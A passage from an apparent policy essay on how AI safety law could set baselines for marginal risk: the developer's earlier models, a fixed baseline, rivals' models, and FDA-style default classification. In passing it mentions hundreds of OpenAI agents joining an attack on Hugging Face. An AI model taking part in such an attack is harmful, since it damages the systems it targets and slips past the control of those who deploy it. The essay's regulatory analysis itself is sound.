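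A regulator could also lower the baseline risk whenever a safer model appears, and never raise it. Developers would then get no reward for being first, because making an unusually safe model would set a harder test for their next one. Applying the lower baseline to the whole industry would solve that problem, but it would turn the comparison with a developer's own earlier model into a comparison with its safest rival.

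### When there is nothing to compare with

A comparison requires a similar existing model, but the most worrying models are those that can do something new. No existing model is comparable to Astra in cybersecurity, because OpenAI's framework reserves the Critical level for threats "with no ready precedent".

Comparing Astra with a human hacker does not work well either. A company that hires a security tester knows roughly how much one person can do in a week and can call the police if that person breaks the law. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if an agent is less likely than a human employee to misbehave in any given hour, it could be more dangerous, because a company can run thousands of copies that may all fail in the same way.

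Under device law, if a company cannot find a predicate, the FDA puts its device in the highest-risk class by default, which requires full approval with evidence of safety and effectiveness. The company can ask for a lighter classification if the device turns out to be low-risk. An AI law could similarly require a comparison for modest updates and an absolute demonstration of safety for models with new dangerous capabilities. This would save a lot of work on routine releases, but the feasibility objection would return for the models that prompted calls for a duty, because their developers would need the absolute demonstration.

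Somebody would have to decide when a capability is new. Developers would have an incentive to describe each model as a small step from the last, and with a release every few months this would often be plausible. The fixed baseline also helps here, because a model that looks like a small step from its predecessor may be a large step from a model released two years earlier.

### When rivals already do it

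The comparison with rivals is the easiest of the three to pass and gives the public the least protection. Suppose five companies offer models, and each model has a 20% chance of giving a particular attacker the help he needs, independently of the others. If he tries all five, he has a 67% chance of getting that help. If one company withdrew its model, his chance would still be 59%, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only eight percentage points. If all five withdrew their models, his chance would be zero.

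Marginal risk can therefore be a reasonable guide for one company, which controls only its own model, but a bad one for a legislature, which can bind all five companies. Anthropic's old policy applied the same logic in its exception for less careful rivals. A law that copied that exception would needlessly adopt the limits of a single company.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also lower safety standards. Under OpenAI's clause, a company whose safeguards cost $14,000 to break could point to a rival whose safeguards cost $58 to break, weaken its own considerably and still be more protective. The condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase offers some protection. But an attacker who already has a $58 option gains little from a second cheap one, so this condition is weakest when a rival is most careless. If several companies have similar clauses, the least careful developer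 in the world sets the minimum standard for all of them.

The comparison is easiest to defend for models that no legislature can control. If a foreign company has released the weights of a model that already helps novices make a known weapon, nobody can recall the copies, and blocking a domestic model that offers the same help would do little to protect people. A law could allow for this by having the regulator, not the developer, publish a list of such models and their capabilities. The allowance would cover only the listed capabilities, and a developer could not use it to excuse weak safeguards by pointing to another company that the same law could have required to do better.
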